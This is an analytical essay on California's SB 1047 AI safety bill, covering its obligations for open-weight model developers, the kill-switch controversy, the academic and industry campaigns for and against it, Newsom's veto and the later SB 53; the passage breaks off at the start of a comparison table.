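A student who downloaded a small open model and fine-tuned it to answer questions about tax law would have had no duties under SB 1047. Neither would the company that published the model, because it wasn't a covered model. In August 2024, no leading open model was covered. Even Llama 3.1 405B was well under half the threshold. The student would have faced almost as little legal risk under the early drafts, which put their main duties on the original developer. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* made this point in response to the critic Dean Ball, who had claimed that the bill would outlaw open models.

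A university lab that spent $200,000 fine-tuning a covered model would also have had no obligations under the bill, because its spending was far below the $10 million threshold. It would not have had to install a shutdown mechanism, pay for an audit or file a report. The company that trained the original model, however, would already have had to test whether people could make it dangerous by modifying it.

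The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for copies that remained the original developer's responsibility. Its definition included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded the lab's $200,000 copy, which was not a covered model either. The wording was almost certainly a mistake, because it would have left out the cheapest and most common kind of fine-tuning. It probably would not have freed the original developer from responsibility, because the developer also answered for harm that the covered model itself had "materially enabled".

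The bill might not have applied to state universities, even if they had trained a covered model from scratch. Its definition of a "person" listed individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, which arguably left out state institutions such as the University of California. It would have applied to Stanford, which is private.

A startup that spent $12 million and used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fine-tune a covered model would have met both thresholds and become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties as a company that trained one from scratch. The original developer would have remained responsible for its own model, and would have been expected to consider whether someone could use it to build another dangerous one. If the startup broke the law and caused harm, its first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The bill left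 unclear whether that cost included the original training. The maximum fine would have been over $11 million if it did, and $1.2 million if only the startup's own spending counted.

A startup that could buy 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for $12 million would have been hard to find in 2024. The bill's main thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, imply a price of about $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, so 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $30 million. Computing would have to become 60% cheaper before $12 million bought that much. Until then, a startup spending $12 million would exceed the spending threshold but not the FLOP threshold, and would have no obligations as a developer.

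The company that publishes a covered model's weights has the most to do:

1. Before training, it must protect the model against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with secrets removed. The protocol must explain how the company will test for dangers, including those that appear after someone removes the safeguards.
2. Before release, it must assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, which is roughly one of the disasters on the February list. It must keep records of its tests and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It may not release the model if the risk is unreasonable.
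3. After release, it must hire an outside auditor every year, send the attorney general signed statements of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

People who downloaded the weights would have had no duties under the bill unless their own fine-tuning crossed its thresholds. The company that released the model could not have used its licence to shift responsibility to them, because the bill declared such clauses void. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a first fine could have reached $10 million and a later one $30 million, and a court could have added damages. But a company that had taken reasonable care would have had a good defence even if somebody later caused a disaster with its model.

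The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's actions had not caused or materially enabled. These exclusions resembled the idea of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier. A company could therefore defend a release by showing that its model added little to what people could already do.

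### The kill switch

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-directs the university's Human-Centered AI Institute, published the best-known attack on the bill on 6 August 2024, when the July text was current. Li (2024) wrote in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* that every model above a certain threshold would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on a model they had downloaded if they feared it might be deleted. She predicted that this would devastate open source and make it even harder for students and researchers to compete with large companies.

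The objection to the shutdown requirement would have been a serious one against the February text. That version defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies on every computer in the possession of "a person", without saying which person. This could mean that a developer only had to switch off copies on its own machines, or that it had to be able to switch off everyone's, which nobody can do once the weights are published. The developer would have had to keep the ability to shut the model down until it made a positive safety determination. Howard (2024) complained about mandatory shutdowns in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* on 29 April, when the bill still contained the ambiguous wording.

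The June amendments removed most of the problem. On 5 June the legislature limited the shutdown requirement to machines belonging to the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and exempted models that people had obtained under a standard licence. A later version from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied to modified copies only if the developer controlled them. Seven weeks before Li wrote, the committee said that the open-source community could "rest easy", because the models people downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

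Gary Marcus, who had testified alongside Altman in 2023, told her in an open letter that, as he understood the latest version, the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Bengio (2024) said the same on 15 August in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office had helped to place, and added that the exception existed so that open-source developers could comply. Both were right, so a student who had downloaded a model had no reason to fear that its developer would switch it off.

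In fairness to Li, the wording was unclear. The committee's summary listed three things that a developer had to be able to stop: training, "a covered model", and modified or unmodified copies "controlled by a developer". The second item lacked the phrase about control. The exception still covered downloaded copies, because they fell under the third item, but readers could only tell this if they knew that the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. The legislature added the missing words in August.

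Her reference to deletion also had some basis in the bill. Versions through July would have let a court order the person responsible for a violation to delete a model and its weights, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The order would have applied to the company that broke the law, and nothing in the bill suggests it would have covered a copy on a student's laptop. The August amendments removed deletion from the list of remedies, although a court could still have issued an injunction.

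One kind of kill switch survived in the final bill, though it had little to do with academics. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, even if those customers were running an open one. The rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, about a thousand times the capacity of the 256 chips that CAIS lent to university researchers.

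### How clear was the hazard standard?

Andrew Ng had objected to a different part of the bill after the Senate passed it in May. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) argued that developers might be liable if someone used their model to do, say, $500 million of damage, and that no developer could ensure this would never happen. He compared a model to an electric motor. He argued that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they might stop people from building guided bombs, but the public would also lose blenders and dialysis machines. He wanted lawmakers to regulate the applications of a model rather than the model itself.

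Ng was right that the standard was vague. Under the May version of the bill, a developer would have had to rule out the possibility that its model "may come close" to a hazardous capability, with a "reasonable margin for safety", but the bill did not specify how close was too close or how wide the margin should be. Ng also pointed out that fine-tuning can remove an open model's safeguards and that users can trick closed models into ignoring theirs. A careful developer might therefore have been unable to give the required certification for any model powerful enough to raise safety concerns.

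But the bill never made developers liable for every harmful use. Even under the May version, a developer would have broken the law by neglecting its duties, not simply because someone misused its model. The bill was aimed at models that made a disaster significantly easier to cause than it would have been without them. Ng's analogy leaves out that comparison. A bomb maker who cannot get a motor from one company can buy one from another, so the motor maker adds very little to the danger.

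In August Li broadened the complaint, saying that developers could not predict every use of their models. Marcus replied that they only had to consider a few extreme harms and take reasonable safeguards against them. This is a good answer to what Li wrote, but it understates the difficulty, because the July text still required "reasonable assurance", and developers had to consider what other people might do with a modified copy.

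By the end of August, the bill had replaced the hazardous capability test with a requirement that developers take reasonable care. That standard is also imprecise, but judges and juries apply it routinely. The final text listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer still could not be certain in advance that it had done enough. Some vagueness was unavoidable, because nobody in 2024 could have written an exact list of tests for models that did not exist yet.

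### Releasing a model and deploying it

Howard's April submission raised several problems that the legislature later fixed. His objection that the definition of a covered model was too broad had merit. The bill's text at the time covered any model trained with enough computing power to match the performance of one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The amount needed would have fallen as algorithms improved. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have been enough by 2026, costing under $3 million at the price implied by the bill's later figures, which a well-funded university could pay. The $100 million minimum added in June solved this problem. Howard also feared fees and criminal liability. The August amendments removed the fees and, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the new penalties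 for perjury.

His deeper objection could not be fixed so easily. In an essay of 17 June, *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard argued that the bill should regulate the deployment of AI in products and services and leave the release of weights alone. The text of 5 June was then in force. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them in a system.
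2. Anyone who has the weights can change the model's behaviour cheaply. Programmers had removed Chinese government propaganda from the model Qwen 2 with about 0.03% of the time that its original training took.
3. A developer therefore cannot build lasting safeguards into a model, and can never show that a released model is safe.
4. A law that requires developers to show safety before release prevents them from releasing large models at all.

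Howard also thought that the bill might accidentally cover almost nothing. The bill defined an AI model as a system that works out how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". He doubted that this included a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been adapted to a task. He warned that if the legislature closed this loophole, the bill would end open releases above the threshold. Staff of the privacy committee then told him that the drafters had always meant the definition for systems. But the committee's amendments moved that wording into a general definition of artificial intelligence and kept the duties on models, so Howard did not get the change he wanted. The final text applied equally to publishing weights and to selling access.

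In an open letter that Howard quoted, Wiener had responded to concerns about open source by saying he wrote the bill so that open-source developers could comply. He said that almost all of them would face no requirements, and that those training models more powerful than any yet released would have to test only for a handful of extreme dangers and install reasonable safeguards if they found any.

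Howard's fourth step is too strong, because the bill did not require a developer to show that a model could never do harm. If experts tried to fine-tune a model to give weapons advice and it still gave no more help than a library, the developer could have published it, even without safeguards. The bill's sponsors likewise promised in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could open-source any covered model after running safety tests and making a reasonable determination.

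Wiener's reassurance also has the gap that Howard identified. If a developer finds that an open model can help someone kill thousands of people, there may be no safeguard that survives fine-tuning, and the developer would then have to withhold the weights. SB 1047 would have banned the open release of such a model, and it is hard to see how a law against catastrophic misuse could have avoided this. Bengio was franker about this than Wiener. He wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise", and that society should decide democratically how much risk to accept.

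A law limited to deployment would have avoided the problem, but nobody would have had a duty to test a model before a million people downloaded it. The company that trained the model is best placed to test it, because it knows the model, can afford the tests, and only has to test once to cover every future copy. This is the best argument for putting some duties on release, at least for models that cost over $100 million to train.

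Howard was also sceptical of duties during training, because a model at that stage is a list of numbers that does nothing unless the developer connects it to outside systems. This weakens the case for requiring a shutdown mechanism during training, but not the case for requiring security, because someone could steal the weights before release.

He also predicted that companies such as Meta would move their open-model work out of California, and that volunteers who wanted to train a model together would have to leave too. They would have had little reason to leave under the final text, which did not require a developer to be based in the state. A company could not have avoided the bill just by moving its engineers to Texas. The bill also counted a group of people "acting in concert" as one person, so a volunteer project could have been a developer wherever its members lived, but only if it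 used more than $100 million worth of computing.

### What Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for

Some open-source organisations tried to change the bill rather than stop it. On 8 August, two days after Li's article, Mozilla (2024) published a letter to Wiener that it had written with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains open models. The three organisations supported the goal of responsible AI development and praised CalCompute, but they thought the July text would harm researchers and small businesses that depend on open models.

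They wanted a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", since the bill said only what the phrase did not mean. A week later Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care". They also thought it unrealistic to make developers specify in advance which tests would show that a model and its modified copies were safe. They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would write a ransom note with it. The August text let developers choose specific tests before release instead of before training, but developers still had to consider modified copies.

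Their letter also criticised the Frontier Model Division's power to decide which models the bill covered. They worried that ordinary startups and universities would soon pass the FLOP threshold, and wanted a clear duty to update it in consultation with academics and the open-source community. The final text dropped the division and gave this power to the Government Operations Agency, which would have had to update the threshold every year and take account of those groups' views. A board that included two academics and a member of the open-source community would have had to approve the result. Finally, their letter asked for a broader definition of open-source AI that included models with some limits on their use. The legislature removed the definition instead.

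So Wiener met or partly met most of their specific requests within weeks. Mozilla still warned at the end of August that the bill could do serious harm to open source. The letter had also asked for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure", with responsibility shared between AI developers and users, but the final text barely changed in this respect. A company that published a covered model would still have had to take reasonable care about what other people might turn it into.

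### Would companies have stopped publishing weights?

In her article, Li asked how universities would train the next generation of AI researchers without access to suitable models. This is a better argument than the one about the kill switch. As with the thresholds proposed in 2023, academics could be exempt from the bill's requirements and still lose access to the next Llama model.

The incentives make this plausible. Keeping control of a closed model would have helped a company show that it took reasonable care. A company that publishes a model gives up control over the copies that others hold, and SB 1047 would not have let it pass the liability on to them. It also earns nothing directly from downloads to offset this extra risk. Its lawyers could therefore have advised against open release even if they thought the bill allowed it.

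Whether a company would release an open model under the bill depends largely on how it weighs unlikely disasters. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of being held liable for $500 million of damage that somebody causes with its model. The expected cost is $500,000, which is very little for a company that has spent over $100 million on training. For a $50 billion disaster at the same odds, the expected cost is $50 million, and losing a single case could ruin the company. Bengio and Marcus both stressed that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. That threshold addresses the fear that universities would have to comply, but they could still lose access to models they cannot afford to train if companies stopped releasing them.

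The danger to academics was still smaller than Li suggested. The bill did not affect any open model then available, so researchers could have kept using Llama 3.1 and earlier models. Companies could also have kept publishing new models below the threshold without any new duties. Ordinary negligence law, which the bill left in place, might already have allowed victims to sue a company that carelessly published a dangerous model. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek fines, and it would have created records that either side could use in court.

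Researchers might also have turned to foreign models. In June 2024, Howard thought two Chinese open models were already generally stronger than Llama 3, and he feared the bill would make Americans depend on them. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese companies still went on to publish some of the strongest open models.

According to Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Wiener argued that the bill made the original developers reduce risks without unduly burdening everyone else. He cited the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and the limits on what developers had to control. These provisions protected people who modify open models but gave companies no reason to publish them.

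In return, SB 1047 offered academics CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could have helped universities run and fine-tune models they already had, or train modest ones of their own. It would not have given them the weights of a model that Meta had decided not to release, and training a replacement would have cost the state over $100 million for a single run. The final text required only a plan for the cluster, due by January 2026, and only if the legislature funded it.

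## Which researchers opposed SB 1047, which backed it, and who organised them?

Academics signed letters both for and against SB 1047. Stuart Russell of Berkeley backed the bill, while three other Berkeley computer scientists headed the best-known letter asking Newsom to veto it. The Turing Award winners also split, with Bengio and Hinton in favour and LeCun against. These letters don't show what most researchers thought, because only people who had heard of a letter and felt strongly about the bill signed it.

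### The letters against the bill

In early August 2024, faculty, postdocs and graduate students at seven University of California campuses, including Berkeley and San Diego, signed a statement opposing SB 1047, as did postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) publicised the statement but did not report how many people had signed.

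The signatories called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They needed open models for their research and thought the bill would discourage companies from releasing them. They also thought its exemptions for open-weight models would only help in the near term. The last point was a good one, since exempting the models available in 2024 would do little to help a student who needed newer ones in 2026.

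They also said that nobody had a scientific way to forecast AI risks or assess a model's capabilities. That point could be used to argue for or against the bill. If the tests are unreliable, a law that depends on them may be premature, but a company that releases a powerful model is guessing about its dangers.

CalChamber led a business coalition against the bill. It wrote in an article that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training, but the legislature had already dropped that term in April.

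The veto letter came in September. Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, all Berkeley professors, were the first three names on the *Open Letter* (2024), which told Newsom that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI, investment and small businesses. The page bears the date 16 September 2023, but the year must be a mistake, since Wiener did not introduce the bill until February 2024. It lists 228 signatories, who described themselves as follows:

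| Occupation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Founders and chief executives | About 80 |
| Staff of investment firms | About 17 |
| Staff of policy groups | 14 |
| University faculty | 10 |
| Students | 8 |
| Others at universities | 3 |
| Everyone else, mainly engineers and managers at companies | About 95 |

Only 21 entries, or 9%, give a university affiliation, and founders and investors outnumber professors by nearly ten to one. Four people appear twice, so the list has 224 different names. Seven signatories came from Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, six from the software company Kindo, and five from the Abundance Institute, a think tank. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University and did not mention his job at Meta.

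Some of the founders and engineers who signed were also accomplished researchers, so counting occupations understates how much the signatories knew about AI. Robin Rombach, the chief executive of Black Forest Labs, had helped create the image model Stable Diffusion. Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The letter still came mostly from the technology industry, although the top three signatories were professors.

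Many signatories added a message to the governor. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which AI research, including safety research, needs. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI and not frighten people out of releasing models. Siddhartha Jain, a scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that the open-source community relies on models that large organisations have already trained, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to publish the weights.

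Other messages were weaker. William Wang, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, said SB 1047 would divert money from teaching and research at the University of California, though the bill did not require the university to spend anything on compliance and arguably did not apply to it. Several founders called the bill regulatory capture. That charge fits SB 1047 less well than the licensing proposals of 2023, because most of the firms supposedly capturing the regulator opposed the bill. Google and Meta had written to lawmakers against it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, and OpenAI also opposed it.

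### The letters for the bill

On 7 August, the day after Li's article appeared, four professors wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". One of the four, Lawrence Lessig, is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known free licences for creative work.

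The professors spent most of their letter explaining how little the bill demanded, and stressed that companies would not automatically be liable if a catastrophe happened. They added that the largest developers had already promised to take many of the same measures voluntarily. They also doubted that companies would abandon California, the world's fifth-largest economy, to avoid safety tests.

Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The professors replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This is a poor argument, because a company has to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers whether or not the danger is real. Their better argument was that the risks were uncertain but probable enough to justify precautions.

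Bengio and colleagues responded to the investors and the companies, but not to the academics who feared losing access to model weights. They did not mention open-source models, which Bengio discussed in his own article a week later.

More academics backed the bill before the veto. In early September a group that again included Lessig conceded that SB 1047 did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors said its supporters included over 70 academic researchers. That is more than three times the number of university affiliations on the veto letter, but the comparison leaves out everyone who signed the August statement, so it does not show that academics favoured the bill.

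Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Axios. They said that the most powerful models might soon help people obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives a total of 113, including 37 who worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

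Those 37 are valuable witnesses because they were well placed to know whether the tests were practical and had something to lose by contradicting their employers. But they were a small minority of the staff at those companies, and as many people signed the veto letter naming Meta as their employer as signed this one from Meta.

### Who organised the two campaigns

After the veto, Ng thanked the people he thought had defeated the bill. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), he credited Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, with organising "significant community efforts". He also thanked LeCun, Hugging Face head Clément Delangue, and Garry Tan, who had rallied the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Ng wrote that Li and Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute had "connected with politicians".

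Investors and academics worked on the same campaign. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website urging people to write to the legislature against SB 1047, and TIME reported that the firm had also invested in Li's new company, then worth $1 billion. Three people from the firm and its cryptocurrency arm signed the veto letter. Stoica and Zaharia had co-founded Databricks, an AI company built on open-source software.

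Y Combinator circulated its own letter, which more than 130 start-up founders signed. It warned that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener disputed this. The threat of jail came from the perjury penalty, which would have applied only to developers who lied to the state about their models. The August amendments removed that penalty.

Universities also belonged to the AI Alliance, an industry-led group that IBM and Meta had launched with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including Berkeley, Cornell and Yale. The alliance raised concerns about the bill in May and favoured a veto in September. A university's membership is weak evidence of what its professors thought of SB 1047, but it let a group started by two large companies speak for academia as well.

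On the supporters' side, CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Friedman's *California's Controversial AI Bill*. After Wiener contacted CAIS about regulating AI, it set up the CAIS Action Fund, which could lobby more freely than a charity. Friedman wrote that the fund had drafted the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the fund's lawyer, said that it had given technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a sponsor can write most of a bill and still leave the final decisions to the legislator.

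Chris Lengerich, the founder of a group called Context Fund, had complained about this network in April. In the group's *Alternative to SB 1047*, he told Wiener that the sponsors had "cherry-picked views from the people they've funded" and that they published their most important writing on blogs, where it escaped peer review. He named nobody whose opinion the sponsors had bought or selected. But the weakness he described was real, and CAIS had been trying to fix it through its work at academic conferences.

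Lengerich also proposed that Wiener replace the bill with legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models, since companies could otherwise ban them from their services. Well-respected security researchers had already asked for such protection in an open letter. It would have helped academics directly, but it would not have required companies to test anything before release.

### The accusation against Hendrycks

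The most specific charge of self-interest concerned Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, announced its public launch on 16 July 2024, selling tools to secure AI models and test them for weaknesses. Critics said Hendrycks was lobbying for a law that would bring his company customers, because the bill required tests and outside audits.

Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the audits in the bill. He said those audits would resemble the work of an accounting firm, which checks whether a company did what it said it would do. Friedman objected that an auditor needs test results to check, and that a developer might buy a tool like Gray Swan's to produce them. She also pointed out that Hendrycks had called himself an adviser, while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

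On 25 July the company announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and continue as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". Gray Swan (2024) added that it took no position on SB 1047 and would never become a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill's supporters, valued the stake at about $20 million.

The critics were right that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. A person who helps write a law should not own part of a company that might profit from it, and he would have done better to sell his stake before he testified for the bill on 2 July. The evidence that money was his motive is much weaker. He had been writing about catastrophic risk for years, the bill would have applied to only a handful of potential customers, and he gave up any profit from his stake, which people who lobby for money do not usually do.

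The accusation continued after he gave up the stake. One signatory of the September veto letter told Newsom that the bill's supporters had "set up their own companies to benefit from it". In November, Fortune (2024) recounted the accusation and his response.

### How much the interests matter

A financial interest is a reason to check what someone says, and many claims about SB 1047 were easy to check. Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Li's company doesn't affect whether her claims were right. She was wrong about the kill switch, but her fear that universities would lose access to new models was reasonable. Similarly, Gray Swan's sales don't affect whether a language model can help someone make a weapon.

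A person's interests matter more when outsiders have to rely on their judgement. Stoica predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. He knew the subject well, having helped create Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which three of the top six open models were already Chinese. But nobody could check his forecast in advance, and his company depended on open-source software, so legislators had reason to seek a second opinion. Chinese companies did take the lead in open models, though not because of SB 1047, which was vetoed.

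Money also influences which experts the public hears from. Plenty of professors already disliked the bill, so Andreessen Horowitz could help them reach the governor without having to change anyone's mind. Open Philanthropy's grants helped people who already feared a catastrophe to work on that risk full time. The funding did not make either group's arguments better or worse.

### How the objections reached Congress

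Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, the day after Li's article and the same day as the letter from Bengio and colleagues. She said that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the standards and tests the bill relied on did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Lofgren cited Kapoor and colleagues' paper on marginal risk when she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. She also cited the NTIA's recent advice against restricting open weights. Like Jain, she argued that if original developers were liable for other people's misuse of their models, companies would stop releasing open models.

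Lofgren also repeated Li's mistake about the kill switch, writing that no entrepreneur would build on a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time".

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation and deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill.

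Wiener announced his last major amendments on the same day. On 19 August, Lofgren wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly, Robert Rivas, with Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, who represented part of Silicon Valley (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They praised the amendments and no longer mentioned kill switches, but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They thought that it would push developers toward closed models, and that the federal government could prevent biological attacks more effectively by controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons. Howard had made a similar argument in 2023.

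Their footnotes show that they combined two academic traditions. They cited Mozilla's statement on openness, which came from people who wanted fewer restrictions on publishing models. They also cited congressional testimony by Emily Bender, who had objected to the 2023 extinction statement, and a paper on AI safety by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe. Bender and Raji wanted governments to deal with harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination. A law that satisfied them might have been stricter than SB 1047 for most companies.

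Lofgren and Eshoo also cited a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford as evidence that claims about AI's abilities had failed under statistical analysis. The paper argued that sudden jumps in ability often come from the way researchers score a test. It did not show that models would never become dangerous, and if a model's abilities grow smoothly, developers can predict them more easily, which makes safety testing more practical.

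It is unclear exactly how the academics' objections reached these members of Congress. Ng credited Li and her institute with talking to politicians, and the timing and content of Lofgren's first letter fit that account. But Lofgren and Eshoo said their staff also consulted industry, open-source developers and venture capitalists, who were all making the same arguments about open models.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, accused the members of echoing the "talking points" of companies that resist regulation. He said the bill did not require anyone to follow federal guidance, and that the government had in any case published some in July. He was also right about the limits of the shutdown requirement.

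Gandhi handled the main objection less well. He pointed to the $10 million rule for fine-tuning, but that gave the original developer no reassurance about the many people who spend less than that on fine-tuning. He also claimed that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons", although neither of the controlled trials published that January had found a significant effect.

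Industry groups cited the congressional letters almost immediately. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight organisations quoted the members of Congress on how hard it is to control what users do, and added that "academics from world-leading universities" opposed the bill. Their source was a web page by Lengerich's group, Context Fund, one of the eight signatories. Newsom therefore heard many of the same objections from professors, from members of Congress who cited professors, and from trade groups that cited both.

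### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom had been wary of the bill long before these letters arrived. At a symposium in May he said that California should respond when inventors of AI such as Hinton asked for regulation, but warned lawmakers not to "over regulate" or "chase a shiny object".

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's design:

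| Newsom's reason | Did researchers who opposed the bill say the same? |
|---|---|
| A law based on a model's size and cost could give false security, because smaller models may be just as dangerous | Partly; they also distrusted compute thresholds, but most wanted fewer models regulated |
| The bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data | Yes; Ng, Howard and Ganguli all wanted to regulate uses |
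| Regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing | Yes; the August statement called the bill's benefits unscientific |
| The bill might hold back innovation that benefits the public | Yes |

Newsom's second reason is the closest match and the least convincing. He complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But a terrorist could ask for help from the same model that writes a dentist's letters, so a model's dangerous abilities do not depend on what most customers use it for. Rules based on use are better suited to problems such as discrimination in hiring, where the harm depends on the setting.

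His point about smaller models would, if anything, justify a broader law than SB 1047. Acting on it would mean regulating some of the universities and start-ups that the $100 million threshold exempted, which few of the academics who welcomed the veto would have wanted.

Newsom did not mention open source, although it was the main complaint of the August statement, the first complaint in the letter asking for a veto and the subject of the most detailed academic criticism. It may still have influenced him. He disagreed with Lofgren about who should regulate AI, writing that California might well need to act alone if Congress did not act.

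One phrase in Newsom's explanation suggests that the congressional letters had some influence. Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used exactly the same words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. He or his staff may have taken them from Lofgren, or both may have used a common source. Either way, the governor's explanation included an argument that academics had been making since 2023, that regulators should respond to demonstrated risks and not to forecasts.

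Ng approvingly quoted Newsom's remarks about evidence, and Marc Andreessen thanked the governor for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". Wiener said it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence, because scientists had helped shape it. He also complained that Newsom's office had not raised these criticisms while the legislature could still amend the bill.

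## Did the opponents of SB 1047 go on opposing AI safety laws?

Many opponents of SB 1047 said they would welcome a better law. The professors whose names headed the *Open Letter* wrote that they were "all for thoughtful regulation" grounded in evidence, and the AI Alliance used nearly the same words. Even the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which called one of the bill's requirements "industry-killing", agreed that rules to promote AI safety were critical.

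After SB 1047 was vetoed, California and New York enacted three other laws on advanced AI, and the debates over them show which kinds of regulation the bill's opponents would accept. Several academics helped to develop lighter rules, while Andrew Ng and some of the trade groups kept objecting. Open-source organisations were less prominent in these state debates, but they campaigned hard in 2026, when officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese open models.

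### What Li and other academics proposed

In 2024 Li, Stoica, Dawn Song and other computer scientists published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted researchers to measure the marginal risk of AI, companies to reveal more about how they build and test their models, and governments to watch for harm after release. They also suggested that lawmakers agree in advance on which findings would lead to which policies. Two legislators who disagree about whether AI will ever help terrorists could still agree on what to do if a controlled trial showed that it did.

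The group included people from both sides. Stoica was the first signatory of the letter asking for a veto of SB 1047, and Song had signed the CAIS statement on extinction risk from AI. Their plan, like the NTIA's advice on open weights, depends on someone producing the evidence before a dangerous model is made public.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. Li led it with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about safety, that outsiders assess the risks, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It did not endorse any particular bill.

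The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also rejected the idea that evidence-based policy has to wait for a disaster. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. It also said the evidence that AI could help novices with biological weapons had grown since the March 2025 draft. By contrast, the signatories of the University of California statement of August 2024 had called SB 1047's benefits "hypothetical".

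Li had not reversed her position, though. She could support the working group's recommendations without giving up any of her main objections to SB 1047. Her article against the bill was mainly about the burden on companies that publish models and the consequences for universities, and the working group did not recommend a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing dangerous models.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

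Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to put the working group's recommendations into law. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "light-touch approach" that was narrower than SB 1047, and proposed further amendments.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025, with the committee's amendments |
|---|---|---|
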